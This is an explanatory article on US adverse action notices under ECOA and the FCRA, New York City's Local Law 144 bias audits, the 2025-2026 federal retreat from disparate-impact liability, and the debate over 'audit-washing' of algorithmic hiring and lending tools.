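# US adverse action notices and bias audit laws, and the charge of audit-washing

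## Disclosure duties, substantive rules and the charge of audit-washing

Lenders use algorithms to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and employers use them to rank or screen out job applicants. US law requires some of these companies to disclose information about the resulting decisions. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice giving the main reasons. An employer in New York City that uses certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by race and sex, and publish a summary of the results. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, proposed in Congress, would require large companies to study the effects of their own systems and report to a federal agency.

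These duties all raise the question of whether making a company explain or test an algorithm regulates the algorithm or takes the place of regulating it. Critics who suspect that audits take the place of regulation call this "audit-washing", which means using a weak or ill-defined audit to make a system look accountable when it is not.

### Two kinds of legal duty

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to reveal something about a decision or a system, such as reasons, test results or the fact that a company uses a tool. A substantive rule is a legal limit on the decision or its outcome. In lending, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) contains both. It requires lenders to state their reasons for a denial and forbids them to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. In hiring, a city law, New York City's Local Law 144, imposes the disclosure duty by requiring a published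 bias audit, while a federal law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

Disclosure duties and substantive rules differ in what puts a company in breach. A lender that refuses a loan for a foolish but lawful reason has fully met its disclosure duty if it reports that reason accurately. Refusing a loan because of the applicant's race is illegal even if the lender's letter openly gives that reason.

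### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Discrimination law prohibits intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment. It has also covered disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face harms one protected group more than another. Such a practice can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court read disparate impact into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful anyway.

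This branch of the law matters most for algorithms. A hiring model has no intent for a plaintiff to prove, and its designers may never have given it anyone's race or sex. It can still lower applicants' scores for a zip code or an employment gap that is more common in one group than in another. Title VII applies to AI hiring tools as it does to any other selection procedure, as an article in the National Law Review explains.

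A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a different practice that, as the National Women's Law Center (2026) puts it in a primer, would meet the employer's needs without the same unjustified harm.

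The four-fifths rule belongs to the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. An investigator calculates the share of each group that a test or tool selects, then divides each share by the highest group's share to get the impact ratio. If a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

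The four-fifths rule is a rough rule of thumb. If a tool passes 500 of 1,000 men and 410 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, which is above the 0.8 threshold, though chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten thousand tries. If it passes 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily explain the gap. The Guidelines allow for both situations. A ratio below 0.8 does not by itself make a practice illegal, since the employer can still justify it at the second step.

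### The case against audits, and the reply

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, and Julia Tréhu, of the German Marshall Fund, set out the charge in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They start from the premise that legislators in Europe and the United States had begun to write algorithmic audits into law before anyone had settled what such an audit is. Auditors of company accounts have a professional rulebook and a regulator, whereas an "algorithmic audit" could be anything from an engineer's internal checklist to an outside investigation.

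Goodman and Tréhu first ask who does the auditing, because a company's own staff, a paid consultant and an outsider with no contract differ in their independence and access. The audit may cover the model alone or the model as recruiters use it, with their cut-off scores and overrides. Audits also lack an agreed standard, so two competent auditors can examine the same tool and publish results that nobody can compare. Finally, a bad finding may or may not oblige the company to repair the tool.

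An audit can give false assurance when the law lets the audited company choose the auditor, the scope and the standard for passing. For example, a vendor might pick its own auditor, have it test the scoring model but not the way customers use it, and publish accurate figures with no pass mark. Employers shopping for software and applicants rejected by the tool will still tend to read "independently audited" as a finding that the tool is fair, though no one has made that finding. Goodman and Tréhu compare this to greenwashing and warn that an inadequate audit can give cover to practices that are already illegal. They argue from incentives, and they published before New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, so their argument is a forecast where that law is concerned.

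Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, are harsher about current practice. They argue that transparency alone does not address risk, that internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing", and that external audits need credible standards, which industry-led efforts lack the credibility to supply. They propose a standing board that writes audit standards and keeps revising them. An earlier version by Manheim and colleagues (2024) argues that a rulebook alone would not be enough, because ChatGPT changed so much within a year or so of its release that an audit standard written for the original product would already have been inadequate. It also points to working models elsewhere, such as financial auditors, who get broad access to a company's internal records while keeping them confidential, and the Food and Drug Administration, which inspects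 drug makers and makes the results public.

Much of that paper concerns advanced general-purpose AI, and the worry about rapid change applies less to a résumé screener that computes a score from a fixed set of inputs. The point about who writes the standard applies equally to hiring tools.

Other critics doubt that better standards would be enough. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a post on the blog site of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, calls current fairness audits "legitimation theater" and warns that they create a false sense that the problem has been dealt with.

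Defenders of audits accept much of this criticism but draw a different conclusion. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), looked at auditing in other industries and argued that AI audits can work if the auditors are third parties the company did not choose, have access to its systems, and are accredited and overseen by a public body. Farley and Lansang (2025), in a note for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, want the government to require and oversee audits of a system's data, model and deployment, carried out by professional auditors who follow established standards. These proposals would fill most of the gaps that Goodman and Tréhu identified, so the two sides are closer than the word "audit-washing" suggests. However, US hiring and lending law has mostly not created the institutions that the proposals call for.

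Another defense is that disclosure supplies evidence for enforcing existing rules. The clearest American example does not involve algorithms. Since 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has required companies with at least 100 employees to report the race and sex of their workforce each year. An employer does not break the law merely by reporting a lopsided figure, but the EEOC has used the reports to set its enforcement priorities and inform some investigations, according to the Associated Press article *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026).

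A bias audit could in principle help a plaintiff more than those reports. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that statistics about a whole workforce do not make a disparate-impact case, because the plaintiff must identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. Rejected applicants rarely know which practice that was. A published impact ratio for one named tool comes much closer to identifying it, though it would get the plaintiff through only the first of the three steps.

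### Weakness and substitution

Critics often claim both that a disclosure duty is weak, because companies can meet it without changing anything that matters, and that it substitutes for a substantive rule. The first claim can be established by looking at what the duty requires and how companies respond. The second requires evidence that the duty displaced or delayed a substantive rule. For example, a legislature might have dropped a ban and passed an audit requirement instead, or a court might have excused a discriminatory tool because it had a clean audit. A weak duty that exists alongside a strong ban on discrimination may be useless, but it isn't a substitute for the ban.

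Five questions help distinguish the claims, and they apply equally to a lender's notice, a New York bias audit and the proposed federal assessments.

1. Is there an outcome standard, meaning some level of error or disparity that the law treats as too much?
2. Does a bad result have consequences for the company, or does the duty end with publication?
3. Who decides coverage? If companies judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, an outsider cannot tell a breach from an exemption.
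4. Who checks the disclosure, and can that person see the underlying system?
5. What substantive law stands behind the duty, and who is willing to enforce it?

Poor answers to the first four questions make a duty weak. The fifth determines how much that weakness matters, and the law on this point has changed considerably since 2022.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute. The agencies have since acted on the order in both credit and employment.

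In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements ECOA. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* counts about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed. The CFPB then adopted it largely as written, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). It published the final rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. The regulation no longer contains an "effects test" and now states that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The National Consumer Law Center says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Bureau's fair lending enforcement has been gutted.

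Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* that it remains unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies, which helps borrowers who want to contest the rule. But ECOA, unlike Title VII, has no express disparate-impact provision for them to rely on. Home loans are a partial exception, because the Fair Housing Act also covers them and the Court recognized disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015.

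In employment, the change came through a legal opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9 by the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the executive branch. The office advised the EEOC that the agency's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, reasoning that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. It would keep disparate impact only as a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and it reads each of the three steps in the employer's favor. First, the worker must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. Second, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Third, the worker must bring specific evidence of an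 equally effective alternative. Few commercial hiring tools would fail the second step on this reading, since a vendor can nearly always describe some plausible link between its score and the job.

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarizes serious objections to the opinion from former agency leaders. They say the presumption of job-relatedness contradicts both Title VII and Supreme Court precedent. They have good grounds under the statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness. They also object that the office relied on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

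The opinion also does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review explains in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). It mainly affects what the federal government will do. The EEOC's enforcement plan of June 2026 puts intentional discrimination ahead of disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In August the Federal Trade Commission, to which companies would report under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, gave up disparate-impact cases, Law360 reports in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

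The four-fifths rule is in doubt. The EEOC has sent a proposed rescission of the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's published agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though the agency says the rescission would not bind other agencies, as the National Law Review notes. The Office of Personnel Management has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, NT Lakis reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

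In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) also proposed to end a disclosure requirement, the workforce reports it has collected from employers for sixty years. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. That objection makes sense only if disclosure changes what companies do. The Justice Department's opinion has made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep voluntarily testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

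In credit, the CFPB narrowed the ban on discrimination but kept the adverse action notice. Lenders must still explain their denials under ECOA, though the Bureau no longer reads that statute as forbidding unjustified disparities. This resembles what critics of disclosure feared, but it is poor evidence that disclosure replaced the substantive rule. The Bureau based the change on its reading of ECOA, and the Justice Department based its opinion on the Constitution. Neither relied on the idea that notices or audits had made the older rule unnecessary.

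## Reasons for denial in credit and consumer reporting law

Congress added the adverse action notice requirement to ECOA in 1976, and the CFPB left it in place in 2026. A Senate report in 1976 called the notice "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the act's ban on discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain a refusal will hesitate to refuse for a forbidden reason. Congress also wanted rejected applicants to learn what had counted against them, so they could improve their credit or correct a mistake.

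The older Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires anyone who uses a credit report or similar file against a person to give that person a different notice. One loan denial often triggers both duties, and lenders can meet them in a single letter. The lender explains the decision to comply with ECOA, and mainly tells the applicant where the information came from to comply with the FCRA.

### The ECOA notice

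A creditor owes an ECOA notice when it denies an application, closes an account, worsens the terms of an existing account or refuses to raise a credit limit. The term "creditor" covers more than banks. In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a car dealer could owe a customer a notice after deciding on its own not to send her loan application to any lender.

The creditor has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can state its reasons in the notice or, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains, tell applicants they have a right to request them. Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones.

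A specific reason must name a factor in the denial. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, because neither statement identifies what was wrong. But under the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence," for example, without adding that the residence was too short.

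The principal reasons are the main factors that the lender actually considered. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons to disclose, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If a lender relies on a credit score, it may name only factors that the scoring system used, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason.

Many lenders score an application first and then have a person review it. The reasons they give for a denial must come from the stage at which the application failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but the reviewer denies the application, the lender must give the reviewer's reasons, even if the score took account of the same facts. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic denial, the lender must name that fact. The lender also can't cite an "incomplete application" when it had enough information to decide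 and denied the application for another reason.

### The FCRA notice

The FCRA requires a notice when a company takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report, meaning one from a consumer reporting agency such as Equifax or a background-check firm. A lender that turns someone down using only its own account records must give an ECOA notice but no consumer-report notice.

The act defines consumer reports broadly to cover information bearing on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living, if someone will use it to decide eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose the act authorizes. The act therefore covers insurers and employers explicitly, and it covers landlords because the authorized purposes include transactions that a consumer initiates, such as applying for an apartment. A landlord who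 refuses a tenant or demands a larger deposit because of a tenant-screening report has taken adverse action.

In *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court decided when an insurer's pricing counts as adverse. It held that a new customer's first premium can trigger a notice, but only if the customer's credit record made the premium higher than it would have been had the insurer ignored credit. The insurer does not owe a notice to a customer whose average credit record only kept them from getting the best rate.

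The notice must name the reporting agency and give its contact details. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, according to RegAlert's list of requirements. The recipient can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the company used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries was one of them. Before rejecting someone because of a report, employers must also provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights, so the person has a chance to object while the job is still open.

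The FCRA does not require the company to give its reasons. The key factors explain why a credit score was low, which may not be why the lender refused the loan. For example, recent inquiries might have lowered an applicant's score, while the lender refused the loan because of their income. For that reason, lenders cannot use the FCRA factors in place of the ECOA reasons under the CFPB commentary. Rejected tenants and job applicants have no ECOA rights in the matter, so they can see their files but may never learn which information led to the rejection.

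The two statutes also differ in who can enforce them. Applicants can sue a lender under ECOA for failing to give reasons. Most courts have read a 2003 amendment to the FCRA as barring private suits over the notice the Act requires after an adverse decision, which leaves its enforcement to government agencies.

### How a lender computes reasons from a score

A traditional credit scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. To find the principal reasons for a denial, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and looks for the largest shortfalls. The CFPB commentary accepts either the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants.

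The choice can change the stated reasons for denial. Suppose an applicant earns 20 points for credit utilization (the share of available credit in use), 30 for length of credit history and 10 for recent inquiries.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilization | 20 | 35 | 15 | 46 | 26 |
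| Length of history | 30 | 50 | 20 | 52 | 22 |
| Recent inquiries | 10 | 20 | 10 | 21 | 11 |

An applicant's main problem may be a short credit history when compared with applicants who barely passed, but high credit utilization when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are true, and the official commentary to Regulation B lets the lender give either. It also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

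With three factors the difference is small, because a lender that lists two reasons will name the same two under either method. But a real scorecard may have a dozen factors, and a lender that lists only four could include a factor under one method and omit it under the other. This matters to applicants because they can change some factors faster than others. They can lower their utilization in a month by paying down a card, but they can only lengthen their credit history by waiting.

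The applicant also can't tell from the reasons how to pass. If the pass mark in this example were 100, the applicant's 60 points would be 40 short. Raising the history score to the near-pass average would add only 20 points, so the application would still fail.

### Machine-learning models and Shapley values

On a scorecard, every factor has its own points, so it is clear how many the applicant lost on each. Many newer credit models don't work this way. A gradient-boosted model, for example, adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and the effect of one factor can depend on the others. High utilization might lower the score a little for someone with a twenty-year credit history and a lot for someone with a one-year history, so there is no single number of points lost to utilization.

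Lenders can use Shapley values to divide a credit score among an applicant's characteristics. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. In credit, the calculation starts with a reference applicant who passed, swaps in the rejected applicant's characteristics one at a time and records how the score changes. Each change depends on the order of the swaps, so the method averages the changes over every possible order.

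A model might score the reference applicant 100 and the rejected applicant 50. Swapping in only the rejected applicant's high utilization lowers the reference score to 90, and swapping in only the short history lowers it to 80. If utilization is swapped in first, it accounts for 10 of the lost points and history for 40. If history is swapped in first, it accounts for 20 and utilization for 30. On average, utilization accounts for 20 points and history for 30, which add up to the full gap of 50 and make history the leading reason.

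On a simple scorecard, the order in which factors are added makes no difference, and a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's shortfall on that factor relative to the reference group. The commentary's two methods are therefore Shapley calculations with different reference groups, and the newer models raise the same problem of choosing one.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains why a calculation that adds up correctly may still not produce a usable reason for denial. The total shows that the method has accounted for the whole gap between the applicant and the reference, but not that the reference was suitable. Lenders may also group related data into blocks, such as everything to do with credit cards, and a large value for that block does not reveal whether the trouble was high utilization, a high balance or a low credit limit. Standard software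 reports values for the individual fields in a block, and adding these up does not generally give the value of the block.

Explanations can also be unstable. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a case study of a model that predicts credit card default, treats consistent explanations as vital for adverse action notices and audits. (SHAP is the most common software implementation of Shapley values.) Consistency is hard to achieve when factors overlap. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points can predict defaults about equally well, yet one may rely more on balances and the other on utilization. Each notice might accurately describe the model behind it, but the applicant would get different advice depending on which model the lender used.

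An explanation that doesn't match the model at all would be a more serious failure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) ties this to the purpose of the notice, since a lender whose explanations need not be faithful could give an innocuous reason when the real basis for the denial was a protected characteristic. Outsiders would struggle to catch this because the notices go to individual applicants, not to a public register.

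### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders had to give specific reasons for a denial even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defense, so lenders could not use a complex model that left them unable to give accurate reasons. In a footnote, the Bureau warned that techniques for explaining a model after the fact, such as Shapley values, only approximate the model. It added that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

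Circular 2023-03, issued the following year, dealt with the sample forms attached to Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. The Bureau said that a lender cannot simply choose the closest reason on the list if the real one isn't there. For instance, if an algorithm marked someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court had already faulted a lender for relying on the sample checklist when it told an applicant only that his credit references were insufficient.

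The Bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The text of the 2022 circular is still on the Bureau's website, so readers could easily mistake it for current policy.

The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars mostly applied rules that are still in force. ECOA requires a statement of reasons, Regulation B requires those reasons to be specific, and the commentary requires them to accurately describe the factors the lender used. The rule against ticking the closest box comes from the regulation's appendix, and none of these provisions makes an exception for complicated models.

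The Bureau's explicit statement that lenders may not use some models is gone, along with its warning about validating approximations. A lender can now more easily argue that its Shapley values are accurate enough.

### True reasons and fair reasons

An accurate notice may still describe a bad decision. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) develops this criticism and separates two problems with machine learning. A model can be inscrutable, so that nobody can tell what rule it applies, or nonintuitive, so that people can see the rule but can't make sense of why it would predict anything. Notices address the first problem. People usually rely on intuition to judge whether a stated reason is a good one, but lenders value machine learning partly because it finds patterns that intuition would miss.

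Under the Regulation B commentary, a lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The applicant learns that the car's age counted against them, but the lender does not have to justify using that factor. Selbst and Barocas want explanations of how developers built the model, including why they chose its data and target, because only that would let an outsider judge whether the rule is justified.

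The first of three replies to this is that the duty limits which models lenders can use, as the 2022 circular made explicit. This constrains design, but only in how explainable a model must be. A transparent scorecard that gives points for the age of a car easily meets the requirement.

The second reply is that notices help people correct errors, and they do, as Congress intended. An applicant who has never missed a payment but is refused for "delinquent credit obligations" knows that something in the file is wrong and can dispute it under the FCRA. This only works when the lender's facts are false, so someone refused because they have an old car has nothing to dispute if the car is in fact old.

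The third reply is that notices were never meant to be the only protection against unfairness, since ECOA also bans discrimination. A notice that listed a protected characteristic as a reason for denial would be strong evidence in a lawsuit, and a lender that gave a false reason to conceal its use of one would also break the disclosure rule. But most unfair factors are neutral on their face, and applicants, who see only their own letters, cannot tell whether a factor excludes one group more than another. Even if they could, the CFPB no longer accepts such a disparity as a violation of ECOA. The reply is weaker now than when Selbst and Barocas were writing, and it increasingly depends on state law.

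### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI models in its loan decisions. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, change its practices to reduce the risk of unfair lending and report regularly on its compliance, according to her office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*.

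The office alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which worked against Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. It also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

The college default rate is the kind of factor Selbst and Barocas had in mind. A lender could disclose it accurately, and the applicant would learn that other people from the same college had failed to repay their loans. Challenging the use of the factor itself required a rule about outcomes. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office based its settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, on the state's consumer protection act, so the case did not depend on the CFPB's reading of ECOA. No court ruled on the allegations.

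Notices played a smaller part in the case. *State Fair Lending Enforcement Is Heating Up*, a commentary on the settlement by the compliance vendor Ncontracts, lists accurate adverse action notices among its lessons for lenders, along with better control of human overrides.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

Job applicants have no equivalent of the ECOA notice, so two of them are trying to use the FCRA. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software to large employers, in a California state court in January 2026. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they allege that Eightfold gathers data about applicants from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, combines it with their applications and scores each person from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They also allege that employers often discard low-scoring applicants before anyone reads their applications.

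The plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. If so, Eightfold had to obtain certain commitments from employers before supplying the reports, and applicants had a right to see and correct their reports. The plaintiffs do not need to prove that the scores are biased. The National Law Review notes that the FCRA provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation. In a class action, these could add up to a very large sum.

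Whether the FCRA covers Eightfold depends largely on where its data comes from and what it does with that data. The statute defines a consumer reporting agency as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to furnish reports to third parties. Scoring applicants seems much like evaluating them. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold replies that it is a software company that neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports, and that the FCRA does not cover every program that handles consumer information. By that account, its product is more like a spreadsheet that an employer uses on its own applicants than a background check. The plaintiffs' best answer would be their allegation about outside data, if they can prove it.

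The complaint also cites a 2024 circular in which the CFPB said that a company could count as a consumer reporting agency if it collects consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. The Bureau withdrew that circular too, on the same day in May 2025, eight months before the plaintiffs filed. They can still make the circular's argument because the statute it interprets has not changed, but they no longer have the agency's support.

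Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March 2026, according to AI CERTs, and filed its latest brief seeking dismissal in July. On October 1, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the consumer-report question as open.

A win for the plaintiffs would give applicants more than New York City's law does, since that law requires notice that an employer will use a hiring tool but not a copy of the resulting score. Applicants still would not be entitled to the employer's reasons. The FCRA's right to correct errors is also difficult to apply to a prediction, because it is much harder to show that a score of 2 out of 5 should have been a 4 than to show that a report lists the wrong job title.

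## What a New York City bias audit calculates and what it misses

Under Local Law 144, job applicants in New York City can see statistics about a hiring tool, though not the reasons for their own rejection. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023.

### The audit, the summary and the notice

The law and its final rule, both in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), forbid employers to screen candidates with a covered hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the vendor or the employer or have a financial interest in either. A vendor may still arrange for an outside auditor to test its product, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors.

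Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website, or link to one. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results for each group. It must stay up for six months after the employer last uses the tool.

The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. It must tell them that a tool will assess them and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will consider. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, states in its FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that once this notice has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool on applicants for any job, including one posted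 that day.

The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available. The final rule states that it does not require employers to provide an alternative, so some law-firm summaries are wrong to call this a right to opt out.

### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

If the tool picks candidates to move forward or sorts them into classes, the auditor must calculate a selection rate for each group. If it scores candidates, the auditor must find the median score of the whole sample and calculate a scoring rate.

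- Selection rate = members of the group who move forward ÷ all applicants in the group
- Scoring rate = members of the group who score above the sample median ÷ all applicants in the group
- Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

The auditor does this for men and women, then for seven racial and ethnic categories taken from a federal workforce report, then for the 14 combinations of the two. A full audit of one tool therefore contains 23 impact ratios.

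These calculations are a minimum, and auditors don't have to add to them. Some do, including Lam and colleagues, whose *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats a review of the company's governance and a risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous test of disparate impact. As Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

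Auditors may test for age or disability bias, but the law does not require it and almost none do, according to *Auditing the Audits* (2025) by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, the most thorough study of the audits produced under the law. The city has no public register of audits, so the team, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, spent hundreds of hours searching for them. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting each set of results for one tool and position as an audit. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. That gap does not show how many companies broke the law, because the law does not cover all such software and the team probably missed some audits.

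### An impact ratio of 0.33

The final rule includes two made-up audits to show employers what is expected. In one, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Some of the results are below, with the number above the median calculated from the city's percentages.

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 50 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
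| Women | 76 | 34 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 12 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 12 | 7 | 58.3% | 0.78 |
| White men | 20 | 7 | 35.0% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 3 | 25.0% | 0.33 |

The comparison by sex looks acceptable under the four-fifths rule, but Asian women scored above the median only a third as often as Hispanic men. The city deserves some credit for requiring audits to test sex and race in combination, because testing them separately would have missed the worst result in the table.

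Once the employer publishes the 0.33, it has met its duty and can keep using the tool. The audit rule sets no threshold, and DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action based on the results. The agency adds that employers must still obey federal, state and city discrimination laws, and it refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. State law may matter more now that federal agencies have retreated from disparate impact. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes an amendment that gives the state's Human Rights Law a disparate-impact test much like Title VII's.

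Low ratios are common in real audits too. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Among individual sets of results, such as one tool's results by race, 23% had a ratio below 0.8. None of those sets compared only men and women. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate, while the rest showed no clear pattern.

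Low ratios can arise by chance, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. An audit with 23 ratios has many chances to produce a low one, and some of the groups are tiny. In the culture-fit example, the ratio for Asian women would have been 0.56 if five of the 12 had scored above the median instead of three. The rule doesn't require auditors to report whether a gap is larger than chance would explain.

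### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In the city's other example, a résumé-screening tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. According to a note under the tables, the calculations leave out another 250 people the tool assessed, whose sex or race was unknown.

Suppose 22 of those 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the other 228 included no Black or white applicants. The Black selection rate would then be 170 out of 412, or 41.3%, and the ratio would fall to just under 0.80. This assumption is pessimistic, because it means the tool selected none of the Black applicants in the unknown group. But the published figures can't rule it out, since the employer has to report the group's size but not how many of its members the tool selected.

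Gerchick and colleagues ran a similar check on the real audits, 83% of which lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. For each group, the team assumed that every applicant with missing data belonged to it, then calculated the group's lowest possible selection rate, as if the tool had rejected all of them, and its highest, as if the tool had selected them all. In the city's illustration, the lowest possible rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640 and the highest 420 ÷ 640, so the true impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

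On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. The paper acknowledges that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Assuming instead that they had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else lowered the share to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty in ratios that audits usually report to two decimal places.

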